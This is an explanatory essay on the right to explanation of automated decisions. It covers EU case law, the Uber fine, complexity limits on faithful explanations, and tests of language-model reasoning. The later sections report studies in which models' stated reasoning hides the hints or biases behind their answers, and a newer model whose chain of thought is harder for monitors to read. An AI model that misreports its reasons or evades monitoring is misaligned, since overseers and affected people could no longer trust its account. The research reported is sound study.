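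The public may also be owed an explanation. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know about and challenge governing power, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. If he is right, private letters to the people affected are probably not enough when a government uses an algorithm on a whole population.

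### When the decision-maker is a person

Human reasoning is often opaque too. Nobody has a right to inspect a loan officer's thoughts, so it can seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

Vredenburgh replies by extending the right to human decisions. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officials arrest and execute a man without ever telling him the charge. No computers are involved, but she thinks he suffers much the same wrong as the teachers in Washington. Some laws already require people to explain their decisions. UK employers, for instance, must give particular reasons for a dismissal if asked. She holds that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people.

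She also argues that holding an institution to account doesn't usually depend on anyone's private motives. The applicant can ask whether the bank's limit on debts is reasonable and whether the bank applied it correctly, and neither answer depends on the officer's psychology. This argument works well for a bank with clear rules, but less well where the officer has a lot of discretion, because the hidden motive may then be what is wrong. Another reason to be stricter with models is that a fault in one affects every applicant the bank assesses, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only the applicants that officer deals with.

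### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still insist on human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

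In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The ruling makes it harder for a lender to avoid these duties by buying a score from an agency and leaving the final step to an employee.

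Lawyers long disputed whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears in the preamble but not in the articles. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the question by confirming the right. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested, despite the refusal, that her credit was very good. It said that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

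An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was true.

The CJEU ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and a system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The judges reasoned that people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't effectively contest it, which closely resembles Vredenburgh's point about accountability.

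The judges added that the Viennese court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. That is very close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

The CJEU rejected Austria's general rule that trade secrecy defeats a request for access. A company that claims secrecy must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This partly answers the expert's worry about checking, because a judge can compare the formula with what the company told CK, even though she may never see the formula herself.

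### Two letters to the loan applicant

Suppose our applicant lives in the EU, and the bank's two-input black box refuses her without any human involvement. The following letter would probably not satisfy the ruling:

> Our automated system gave your application a score of 0.35. We attach the formula, which has 4,000 terms, and a record of every step in the calculation.

Everything in it may be true, but she couldn't tell from it what had counted against her. A letter saying only that the bank had considered her "financial circumstances" would also probably fail, because it doesn't say which data the bank used. This one would probably suffice:

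> Our computer system refused your application without a member of staff looking at it. It used two facts about you: your income of 28,000 and your debts, which equal 45% of your income. It compared them with the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely you are to repay. You scored 0.35, and we lend to people who score 0.45 or more. Your debts lowered your score, and your income raised it a little. You would have passed with debts at 37% of your income, or with an income of 40,000 and debts still at 45% of it. If either figure is wrong, or if you think we should consider something else, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

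The letter would probably suffice, though the CJEU left the final judgement to national courts. It must also describe what the model actually did. Even a clear letter could break the rule if the bank took its reasons from an unfaithful post-hoc explanation.

Because the bank must identify the data, it is less free to choose a convenient explanation. If the model also used her postcode, a letter that left this out would probably be inadequate, even if both statements about what would have changed the result were true. But the ruling doesn't clearly require the bank to mention every change that would have got her the loan.

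The letter also falls short of Vredenburgh's standard because it doesn't say why debts should count against anyone. The bank could fix that by adding a sentence such as "Among our past borrowers, people with debts above 40% of their income missed payments twice as often as others." The applicant could then argue that her circumstances are different.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It applies to decisions that are based on a high-risk AI system's output and have significant adverse effects, even if a person makes the final decision. Whoever uses the system must clearly explain its role in the process and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

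Under the original Act, Article 86 and the requirements for Annex III systems were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Annex III requirements, which The National Law Review says will apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its formal date may not have moved. But it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so our applicant probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

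### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR fine so far. The case began with a complaint by 171 French drivers and covered Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them, and automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, distinguish two findings in the decision.

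The authority found that Uber broke the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions, because no person assessed a case before a driver lost income. The French regulator, the CNIL, which worked on the investigation, specifies in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the breach covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. Uber would still have broken this rule if it had sent every driver a complete and faithful account of the software's reasons.

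In its other finding, on transparency, the authority held that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decision-making. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the published summary does not show how much of the fine was for each finding. It would therefore be wrong to describe the whole sum as a penalty for failing to explain.

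Uber is appealing the fine. According to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The Dutch regulator says Uber has since stopped the violations.

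Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €10m over drivers rights* (2024) describes an earlier fine that was purely about information. The privacy authority fined Uber because it had not fully disclosed how long it kept drivers' data or named the non-European countries where it shared the data, and had obstructed drivers who tried to exercise their privacy rights. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the authority, argued that people who don't know how a company handles their data can't tell whether it is treating them unfairly, and so can't stand up for their rights. Uber is contesting that fine as well.

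The requirement for human review also gives some support to the autonomy-based view. The National Law Review warns that routine approval of a system's recommendation probably won't count, and that the reviewer needs enough information, authority and ability to depart from it. A reviewer who sees only the word "fraud" on a screen can do little but agree, and so may need an explanation as much as the driver does.

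Some people don't know they have these rights, and the rights themselves may change. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five Dutch residents surveyed didn't know they had a right to human intervention. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a set of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. Britain has already relaxed its version. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that UK companies can now rely on their legitimate interests to justify automated decisions, which EU companies cannot. UK companies must still tell people about the decisions and let them contest the result, with a human review if they want one.

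### The United States and Australia

The main US duty to explain refusals applies only to credit. Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate principal reasons for a refusal, whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. A letter saying that the applicant's score was too low would not meet this requirement. "Your debts are too high for your income" probably would, if that was a principal reason, and the bank wouldn't have to say how far the debts needed to fall. But a bank that takes its reasons from feature attributions can still influence which one counts as "principal" by choosing the reference applicant used for comparison.

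Lenders that use complex models might claim that they can't identify the reasons for a decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, advised in 2022 that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. That guidance interprets an existing duty under Regulation B, so lenders would still owe accurate reasons if the bureau withdrew the guidance.

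Australia's new duty is much more general. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its privacy principles must state in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make significant decisions, and the kinds of decisions involved. The Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) notes that the duty also covers programs that substantially and directly inform a human decision, and that these could include a spreadsheet with formulas. The privacy regulator expects the duty to cover credit approvals. Organisations can generally leave out trade secrets and detailed technical information.

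An Australian applicant could therefore learn before applying that a bank uses income and debts to assess loans. If the bank refused her, she couldn't learn from the policy which of them had counted against her or what to change. Such a policy also wouldn't have exposed the error in the welfare algorithm. The government could have correctly written that it used people's income to identify overpayments, without mentioning that the program spread that income evenly over the year.

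## What mathematics says about short and faithful explanations

The CJEU wants explanations that are concise and true to the procedure a company actually applied. A short account of one decision can meet that standard. It is much harder to give a short account that is exactly right about everything a model does, and the simplest proof, a counting argument, shows that this is impossible for most conceivable models.

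### More rules than descriptions

Suppose a bank records ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether her debts exceed 40% of her income. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible files. A decision rule accepts or refuses each one, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

Now suppose an explanation can be at most 200 bits long, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. At eight bits per character, "Refuse if debts above 40%" uses all 200. The number of strings of up to 200 bits is

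1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰⁰ = 2²⁰¹ − 1

A rule that gives a yes-or-no decision in each of 1,024 cases can be written as a table of 1,024 bits. Under any fixed way of reading strings of bits, each string describes at most one rule, so fewer than one rule in 2⁸²³ has an exact description of 200 bits or fewer. Even with 1,000 bits, the share is below one in eight million.

Even if we allow some mistakes, short descriptions still can't cover most rules. A description that can be wrong about a fifth of the files can serve for fewer than 2⁷⁴⁰ different rules. All the 200-bit descriptions together then cover fewer than 2⁹⁴¹ rules, a negligible share of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules.

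Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues for a stronger claim: nearly all rules chosen at random are so irregular that any description even slightly shorter than the full table must be wrong about at least a quarter of the files. This can't be right, because a description of little more than 614 bits could list the decisions for 614 files and give the more common decision for the other 410. It would be wrong about at most 205 files, or a fifth. Rao's proof works only for descriptions up to about 18% of the table's length.

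But banks don't choose their rules at random. A scorecard for the ten facts needs ten point values and a pass mark. If these are whole numbers between −100 and 100, they take eight bits each, or 88 bits in total, plus a brief instruction to add up the points. Every such scorecard therefore belongs to the tiny minority of rules with short descriptions.

Neural networks are also biased towards simple rules. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) tested small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and random weights. The rules that came up most often were all simple, meaning that a compression method could greatly shorten their tables of outputs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews several studies of this kind and finds the same bias in all of them.

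Seven inputs are far fewer than a real lending model uses, and a person can't necessarily understand a table that a computer can compress. Still, these results suggest that a particular bank's model may well have a short explanation, even though the counting argument shows that no method can briefly explain every possible rule.

### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a particular model is the length of the shortest computer program that does exactly what the model does. The same measure applies to texts. If someone writes "01" a million times, the result is two million characters long, but a one-line program can print it. A text with no pattern has no program much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference, because a fixed program can translate one language into another.

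No general method can compute this length. Any program that reproduces a model gives an upper limit, but there is usually no way to prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. A network with billions of weights might have a compact equivalent that nobody has found.

A short program can also be impossible to understand. If a developer fills a network with a billion weights from a random number generator and records the generator's starting value, a very short program can reproduce the whole network. A loan officer who read that program would learn nothing about why the network refused anyone a loan.

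### What Rao proves

Rao defines an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and counts it as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below some limit. His main result, which he calls the complexity gap theorem, is that an explanation must disagree with the model on at least one input if it is shorter than the shortest program for the model by more than a fixed constant.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, the two would be the same function, so the explanation's program would also be a program for the model. But that program is shorter than the model's shortest program, which is a contradiction. Rao's companion result, that the shortest perfect explanation is exactly as long as the model's shortest program, follows just as directly. Rudin makes much the same point informally when she argues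 that a perfectly faithful copy would make the black box unnecessary.

Proving that a shorter explanation must be wrong about at least one input is a weak conclusion, because the explanation may still be right about almost all the others. Suppose a bank's model applies a scorecard to a million customers, but also refuses 100 customers whose account numbers someone drew at random. Listing each of those numbers takes up to 20 bits, so the list can make up most of the model's shortest program. An explanation that gives only the scorecard is much shorter than the model, yet it is right about at least 99.99% of customers.

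Rao also examines how the length of an explanation grows with the number of inputs. He assumes the model's score changes smoothly, so that similar files get similar scores. His method divides the space of possible files into a grid and records one score per cell. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1, the scores of two files never differ by more than the distance between them, and the explanation must be within 0.05 of the true score everywhere. The grid then needs the following numbers of cells.

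| Inputs | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 225 |
| 4 | 160,000 |
| 10 | about 1,100,000,000,000,000 |

The size of the grid gives only an upper limit on the length of an accurate explanation, because a model can be described in other ways. It therefore doesn't support Rao's conclusion that this length grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A model that averages its ten inputs is just as smooth, and one sentence describes it exactly.

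He offers a second theorem as the matching lower limit, but working through it gives a required length that grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Even that limit can't hold for every smooth model, because a model that gives everyone the same score needs almost no explanation.

A counting argument fills part of this gap. If we divide the range of each of the ten inputs into nine parts, we get 9¹⁰ cells, or about 3.5 billion. In each cell, the score can either rise or dip by slightly more than 0.05 around its usual level. Every pattern of rises and dips is a different smooth model, and no single explanation can be within 0.05 of two of them, so most of these models need explanations of around 3.5 billion bits. Some smooth models therefore do need impossibly long explanations as inputs are added, but a model trained on loan records may not be one of them.

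Rao sees reason for optimism in real data, which often fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs because facts such as income and debts tend to move together. If files with 1,000 inputs vary in only about ten independent ways, the grid needs to cover only those ten.

### Explaining the model near one file

A local explanation, which only has to be right about files similar to the applicant's, can't be harder to find than one that has to be right about every file, because any explanation that is right about every file is also right about the similar ones. This is another of Rao's results that follows directly from the definitions. He also gives a more ambitious theorem, that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size.

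Rao's proof works when the neighbourhood is so small that the score barely changes within it. The explanation can then be a single number, such as "files like yours score about 0.35". For larger neighbourhoods, he describes a program that finds which part of the neighbourhood a file belongs to and returns the right score for it, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store the scores.

Suppose each percentage point of debt changes our loan applicant's score by at most 0.02, and the bank accepts errors of up to 0.05. The theorem then covers debts within 2.5 points of her current 45%. But she would pass only with debts at 37%, eight points away, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a short explanation of the change she cares about most.

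### Rao's claim about regulation

Rao derives what he calls a regulatory impossibility theorem from these results. He argues that no system of regulation can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. Regulators would have to limit how complex models can be, accept some error in explanations, or accept that people won't understand the models.

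The weak step is the claim about "negligible" error. The complexity gap theorem rules out an error-free explanation of a model too complex for anyone to take in. Rao claims that the error also becomes substantial as the gap in complexity widens, but the result he cites for this doesn't depend on the size of the gap. For yes-or-no decisions, it guarantees only that the explanation gets at least one decision wrong. In the example of the bank with 100 exceptions, the gap is large but the error rate is 0.01%.

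Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may make contradictory demands, because it requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. The demands would conflict if interpreting an output required a short and perfect copy of the model. The CJEU's ruling on credit scores, under a different law, required much less.

### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

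Rao's main results concern how closely an explanation can match a model, not how well the model performs. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that a model can't perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both completely faithful and interpretable by people. Their theorem applies to explanations of any kind, unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about feature attributions.

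They have in mind systems such as chatbots, which choose among possible outputs with certain probabilities. An explanation is completely faithful if a computer, using a fixed method of interpretation, could work out from it the exact probability of every output. In symbols, their result is

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

X is an input, Y is the correct or desired output, and E is the average over cases. Q(Y|X) is the probability that the model gives that output. The term −log Q(Y|X), called the log perplexity, measures in bits how poorly the model performs. It is 0 if the model is certain to give the right output and 3 if the probability is one in eight. ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, and C(Y|X), the complexity of the right output, is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X. The constant c is the same for every model. Apart from c and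 the logarithmic term, the log perplexity plus the length of the explanation must on average be at least the complexity of the right output.

The proof turns an explanation into a program:

1. Use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output.
2. Give each output a code, with shorter codes for likelier outputs. The code for Y then takes about −log Q(Y|X) bits.
3. Combine the explanation, the code for Y and a fixed decoding program.

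The result is a program that produces Y from X, so it can't be shorter than C(Y|X). The logarithmic term covers the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends, and the negative constant c accounts for the decoding program.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the text of a law, and the shortest program that prints the text takes 100,000 bits. A chatbot that is almost certain to reproduce the text has a log perplexity near zero, so a completely faithful explanation of how it responds to this request needs about 100,000 bits. For a much worse chatbot, with a log perplexity of 60,000 bits, the explanation might need only 40,000.

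Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. They point out that the code and weights of an openly published model are already a completely faithful explanation of it. A small language model with seven billion weights takes up 28 billion bits even after heavy compression. A person reading day and night at normal speed would get through about four billion bits a year and would need seven years to finish.

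### How far the theorem reaches

Suzuki and Wang assume that an interpretable explanation must at least be short, but they don't try to define interpretability. Their proof needs only this assumption, because ruling out short explanations then rules out interpretable ones too. The theorem doesn't show that a short explanation will be understandable. It also applies only to completely faithful explanations. They leave for future work how much shorter an explanation could be if a small error were allowed.

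In the law example, a completely faithful explanation has to be long because anyone could reconstruct the law from it. A user who wants to know why the chatbot quoted this law and not another doesn't need an explanation that contains the whole text.

The theorem can also require only so long an explanation for one request. A program can always produce an output by simply printing it, so C(Y|X) is never much more than the length of the output. If a chatbot's answer is 300 words long, the theorem can't require an explanation much longer than that, which someone could read in a minute or two. An explanation of the chatbot's behaviour on all requests would have to be at least about as long as the longest explanation that any single request needs. In practice it would probably be far longer, but this theorem doesn't show how much.

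Randomness doesn't make an explanation longer either. The record of a million coin tosses has no short program, but no model can predict the tosses, so even the best model has a log perplexity of a million bits. "Each toss is fair" explains that model completely. A theorem in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) generalizes this. The average complexity of outputs exceeds their unavoidable unpredictability by at most about the length of the shortest program for their probabilities. Suzuki and Wang's inequality therefore never requires an explanation to be much longer than that program.

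The inequality matters most when the right output is predictable but needs a long description, as with the text of the law. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* discusses the extreme case, in which one long, patternless output is certain. Suzuki and Wang use a similar example to show that their inequality can require arbitrarily long explanations. Because nobody could generate good text before large language models existed, they expect everyday language to be complex enough for the inequality to matter, though they accept that no calculation can confirm this.

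The bank's decision is different because a very short program can print "refuse" whatever is in the applicant's file, so C(Y|X) can't exceed a small constant. Once c is added, the right-hand side of the inequality is almost certainly below zero, and the left-hand side is never negative. The inequality then holds even with an empty explanation, so we learn nothing about the loan from it.

"The model always refuses this exact file" is a completely faithful explanation by Suzuki and Wang's definition, because it gives the probability of both possible outputs. It is also short, but the applicant learns nothing from it about her debts. Suzuki and Wang note that their theorem can also cover a model's internal calculations if these are counted as part of its output. The output would then be long again, and the inequality might matter.

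Even the length of an output can be misleading. According to *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), a choice between two messages carries at most one bit of information, however complex the messages are. If the bank's model printed one of two long standard letters instead of "accept" or "refuse", C(Y|X) could be large, but the decision would be no harder to explain.

### Exact answers and stated errors

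These theorems still allow the bank to explain a single decision exactly, for instance by telling the applicant that she would have passed if her debts had been 37% of her income.

The bank can also keep the rest of her file fixed and try every whole percentage of debt from 0 to 100 with every income from 0 to 200,000, in steps of 1,000. That takes 20,301 runs and shows exactly how debt and income affect her result across the grid. If the pattern is regular, the bank can describe it in a sentence or two. If it isn't, the bank may only be able to give her a chart.

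The bank can offer an approximate explanation of the model as a whole and state how often it is wrong. Suppose it writes a ten-line rule and compares it with the model on 1,000 randomly chosen applications. If the two disagree on 30, the bank can be 95% confident that the rule differs from the model on roughly 2% to 4% of similar applications. This average is useful to a regulator, but the bank still has to run both the rule and the model on our applicant's file to find out whether she is one of the exceptions.

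How faithful an explanation appears also depends on the cases used to test it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes measuring faithfulness on the cases that matter to the person using the explanation, and allowing simplification elsewhere. A regulator might care most about applicants close to the pass mark, where a small inaccuracy can change the decision. A rule could agree with the model on 97% of all applications but disagree on a third of those close to the pass mark.

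Rao's proposal for regulators doesn't depend on the disputed step, though his impossibility theorem does. He suggests that a requirement specify the kind of explanation, the largest acceptable error, and a limit on complexity that people can manage. For example, a regulator could ask for a rule of at most ten lines that matches the bank's model on 95% of all applications and on 95% of those near the pass mark. If the bank produced such a rule, it would prove that the requirement was achievable for its model, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it impossible, because there is no general way to calculate how short an explanation could be.

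## How far a language model's decision can be explained today

A bank that assesses applications with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can ask the model why it refused someone. The model will write a clear answer within seconds, perhaps that her debts are too high for her income. But it produces these reasons as it produces all its text, by choosing likely words one after another, and this process doesn't guarantee that the reasons describe the computation behind the refusal. Methods such as LIME and SHAP may therefore still be needed.

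A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the method it used. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when asked how, described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Its internal activity showed a different method. Some components estimated that the total was near 92, while others determined that it must end in 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training data but learned to add through a separate process.

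An explanation that a model writes after its answer, often called a rationale, cannot have affected that answer. Many models also write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to be the real reasoning, because each new word depends partly on the words already written. Researchers can also analyse the model's internal activity instead of its text, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the sum.

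### Adding a hint to the question

The basic test of written reasoning has four steps:

1. Put a question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that favours a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Suppose a model recommends approving a loan application. A tester then adds a note that a senior colleague would refuse it, and the model recommends refusal. If the model's reasoning covers only the applicant's debts, it omits the note that changed the recommendation.

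Miles Turpin and colleagues used hidden cues of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they found that text suggesting a particular answer significantly shifted the models' outputs, but the models' reasoning did not mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that these models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of the cases where they had used one.

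Later results vary more. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites a 2026 evaluation by Young of 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Their faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. The paper cites another experiment in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy. This is unsurprising, since such training doesn't reward a model for accurately describing how it reached its answer.

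Researchers disagree about how much it proves when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) claims that such a chain of thought can still be faithful. Any short account leaves something out, and the applicant's debts may have influenced the decision along with the colleague's note. In a loan decision, though, the omitted factor can matter more than the ones mentioned, as it would if the model had used the applicant's postcode without saying so.

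*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and different explanations when run twice on the same question. Some switches would therefore have happened without the hint, and a tester needs to run each version several times to find out how many. The article also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse, so a bank should include that request when it tests the model.

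According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier researchers tested Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it, then checking whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same through all of these changes, the written steps probably weren't producing it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test that needs no hint. A tester asks the model whether applicant A is a worse risk than applicant B, then whether B is a worse risk than A. A model that answers yes both times, with a plausible argument for each, can't be following the arguments it writes.

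Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain why no single test is enough to show whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The model may justify an answer it had already reached, which hints can expose. It may need to write text to compute the answer even though the words don't describe the computation, which altering the text can reveal. Or the exact wording may carry information that a human reader can't see, in which case paraphrasing it should make the answers worse.

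### Predicting the model from its reasons

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because hints change fewer of their answers. If a hint changes only three answers in a thousand, the tester has only three cases to study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admits that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They propose testing whether reading a model's explanation makes someone better at predicting what the model will do with a similar case, which doesn't depend on misleading the model. An explanation that reveals how the model decides should improve those predictions.

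They gave a model a short description of a person and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, along with an explanation. A second model then had to predict the first model's answer for a real person who differed in at most two recorded facts. It made one prediction without the explanation and another with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

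(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the second model predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without the explanations and 79 with them. It has gained 9 correct predictions out of a possible 30, so the score is 0.3. A score of 1 would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score would mean that they made the predictions less accurate.

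Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. The results were similar when the researchers used the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. Scores varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. None of the tasks was a lending decision, although one was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

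Part of the shortfall comes from the models' own inconsistency. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 35.6%, but even perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have given a score of only 77.8%, because it sometimes departed from them. Measured against that limit, more than half of the achievable improvement is still missing.

Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. The principle sounded reasonable, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so its answer depended on the victims' sex.

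In the income task, changes in education and occupation were more likely to produce such failures than changes in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that most of the failures came from the models' difficulty in describing how they used relevant facts, not from concealed bias. The models may still have used race or sex, since the finding shows only that their explanations weren't especially misleading when those facts changed.

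They also tested whether a model has any special insight into itself by replacing its explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so they apparently contain some information that another model lacks. But the substitutes scored about nine-tenths as well, so a different model could supply most of the benefit by writing a plausible argument for the same answer.

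The case for written reasons is real but modest. They improve predictions on average, but Mayne and colleagues accept that an average improvement may not be enough where safety is critical. Mayne and colleagues also tested models with no evident incentive to misreport their reasons, and leave open whether the results would hold for models with such an incentive.

### What developers report about the newest models

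OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that its "monitorability" has decreased, meaning that someone reading its chain of thought is less likely to detect misbehaviour than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text. However, it also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

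Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't show how often Astra's reasoning would mislead a loan officer. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

Davies and Bearman compared what the leading developers had published by mid-October 2026. They report that Astra's documentation also suggests its reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. Anthropic's tests keep finding unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than past ones, but still legible and informative. None of the three developers publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and their tests measure different things, so a bank can't use the published figures to choose the model with the most faithful reasoning.

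The bank may not be able to read the full chain of thought. Developers may withhold it because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. The reasoning can also drift away from ordinary English. When OpenAI published extracts from its agents' reasoning in an incident report, it added plain-language interpretations.

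Models can also do a growing amount of work without writing out their reasoning. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, tested this with more than 30,000 questions and compared the results with how long people take. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person just over three minutes. The length of task models can do this way has doubled roughly every year for six years. Gould and Ward's median forecast is that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. A loan officer may need only a few minutes for a simple application, so a model could plausibly decide one without writing down the steps that mattered.

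New designs could let a model do more of its reasoning outside the text. According to press reports, Astra uses one such design, called a "looped" architecture, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

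### Tracing one answer through the network

If the text is an uncertain guide, the alternative is to look at the computation. Lindsey and colleagues do this with an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps between one prompt and one piece of output. They build it as follows:

1. They train a second network to imitate parts of the first. A single unit in a language model usually does many unrelated jobs, so the imitation uses 30 million "features" instead, of which only a few are active at once. Many of them correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or high blood pressure.
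2. They run the prompt and record the active features. Whatever the imitation gets wrong goes into the graph as an error term, which nobody can interpret. They copy the original model's pattern of attention, which moves information between words, and don't try to explain it.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, and draw the effects as arrows.
4. They remove the features and arrows that contribute little.
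5. They label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
6. They suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the imitation, which may work differently from the real model.

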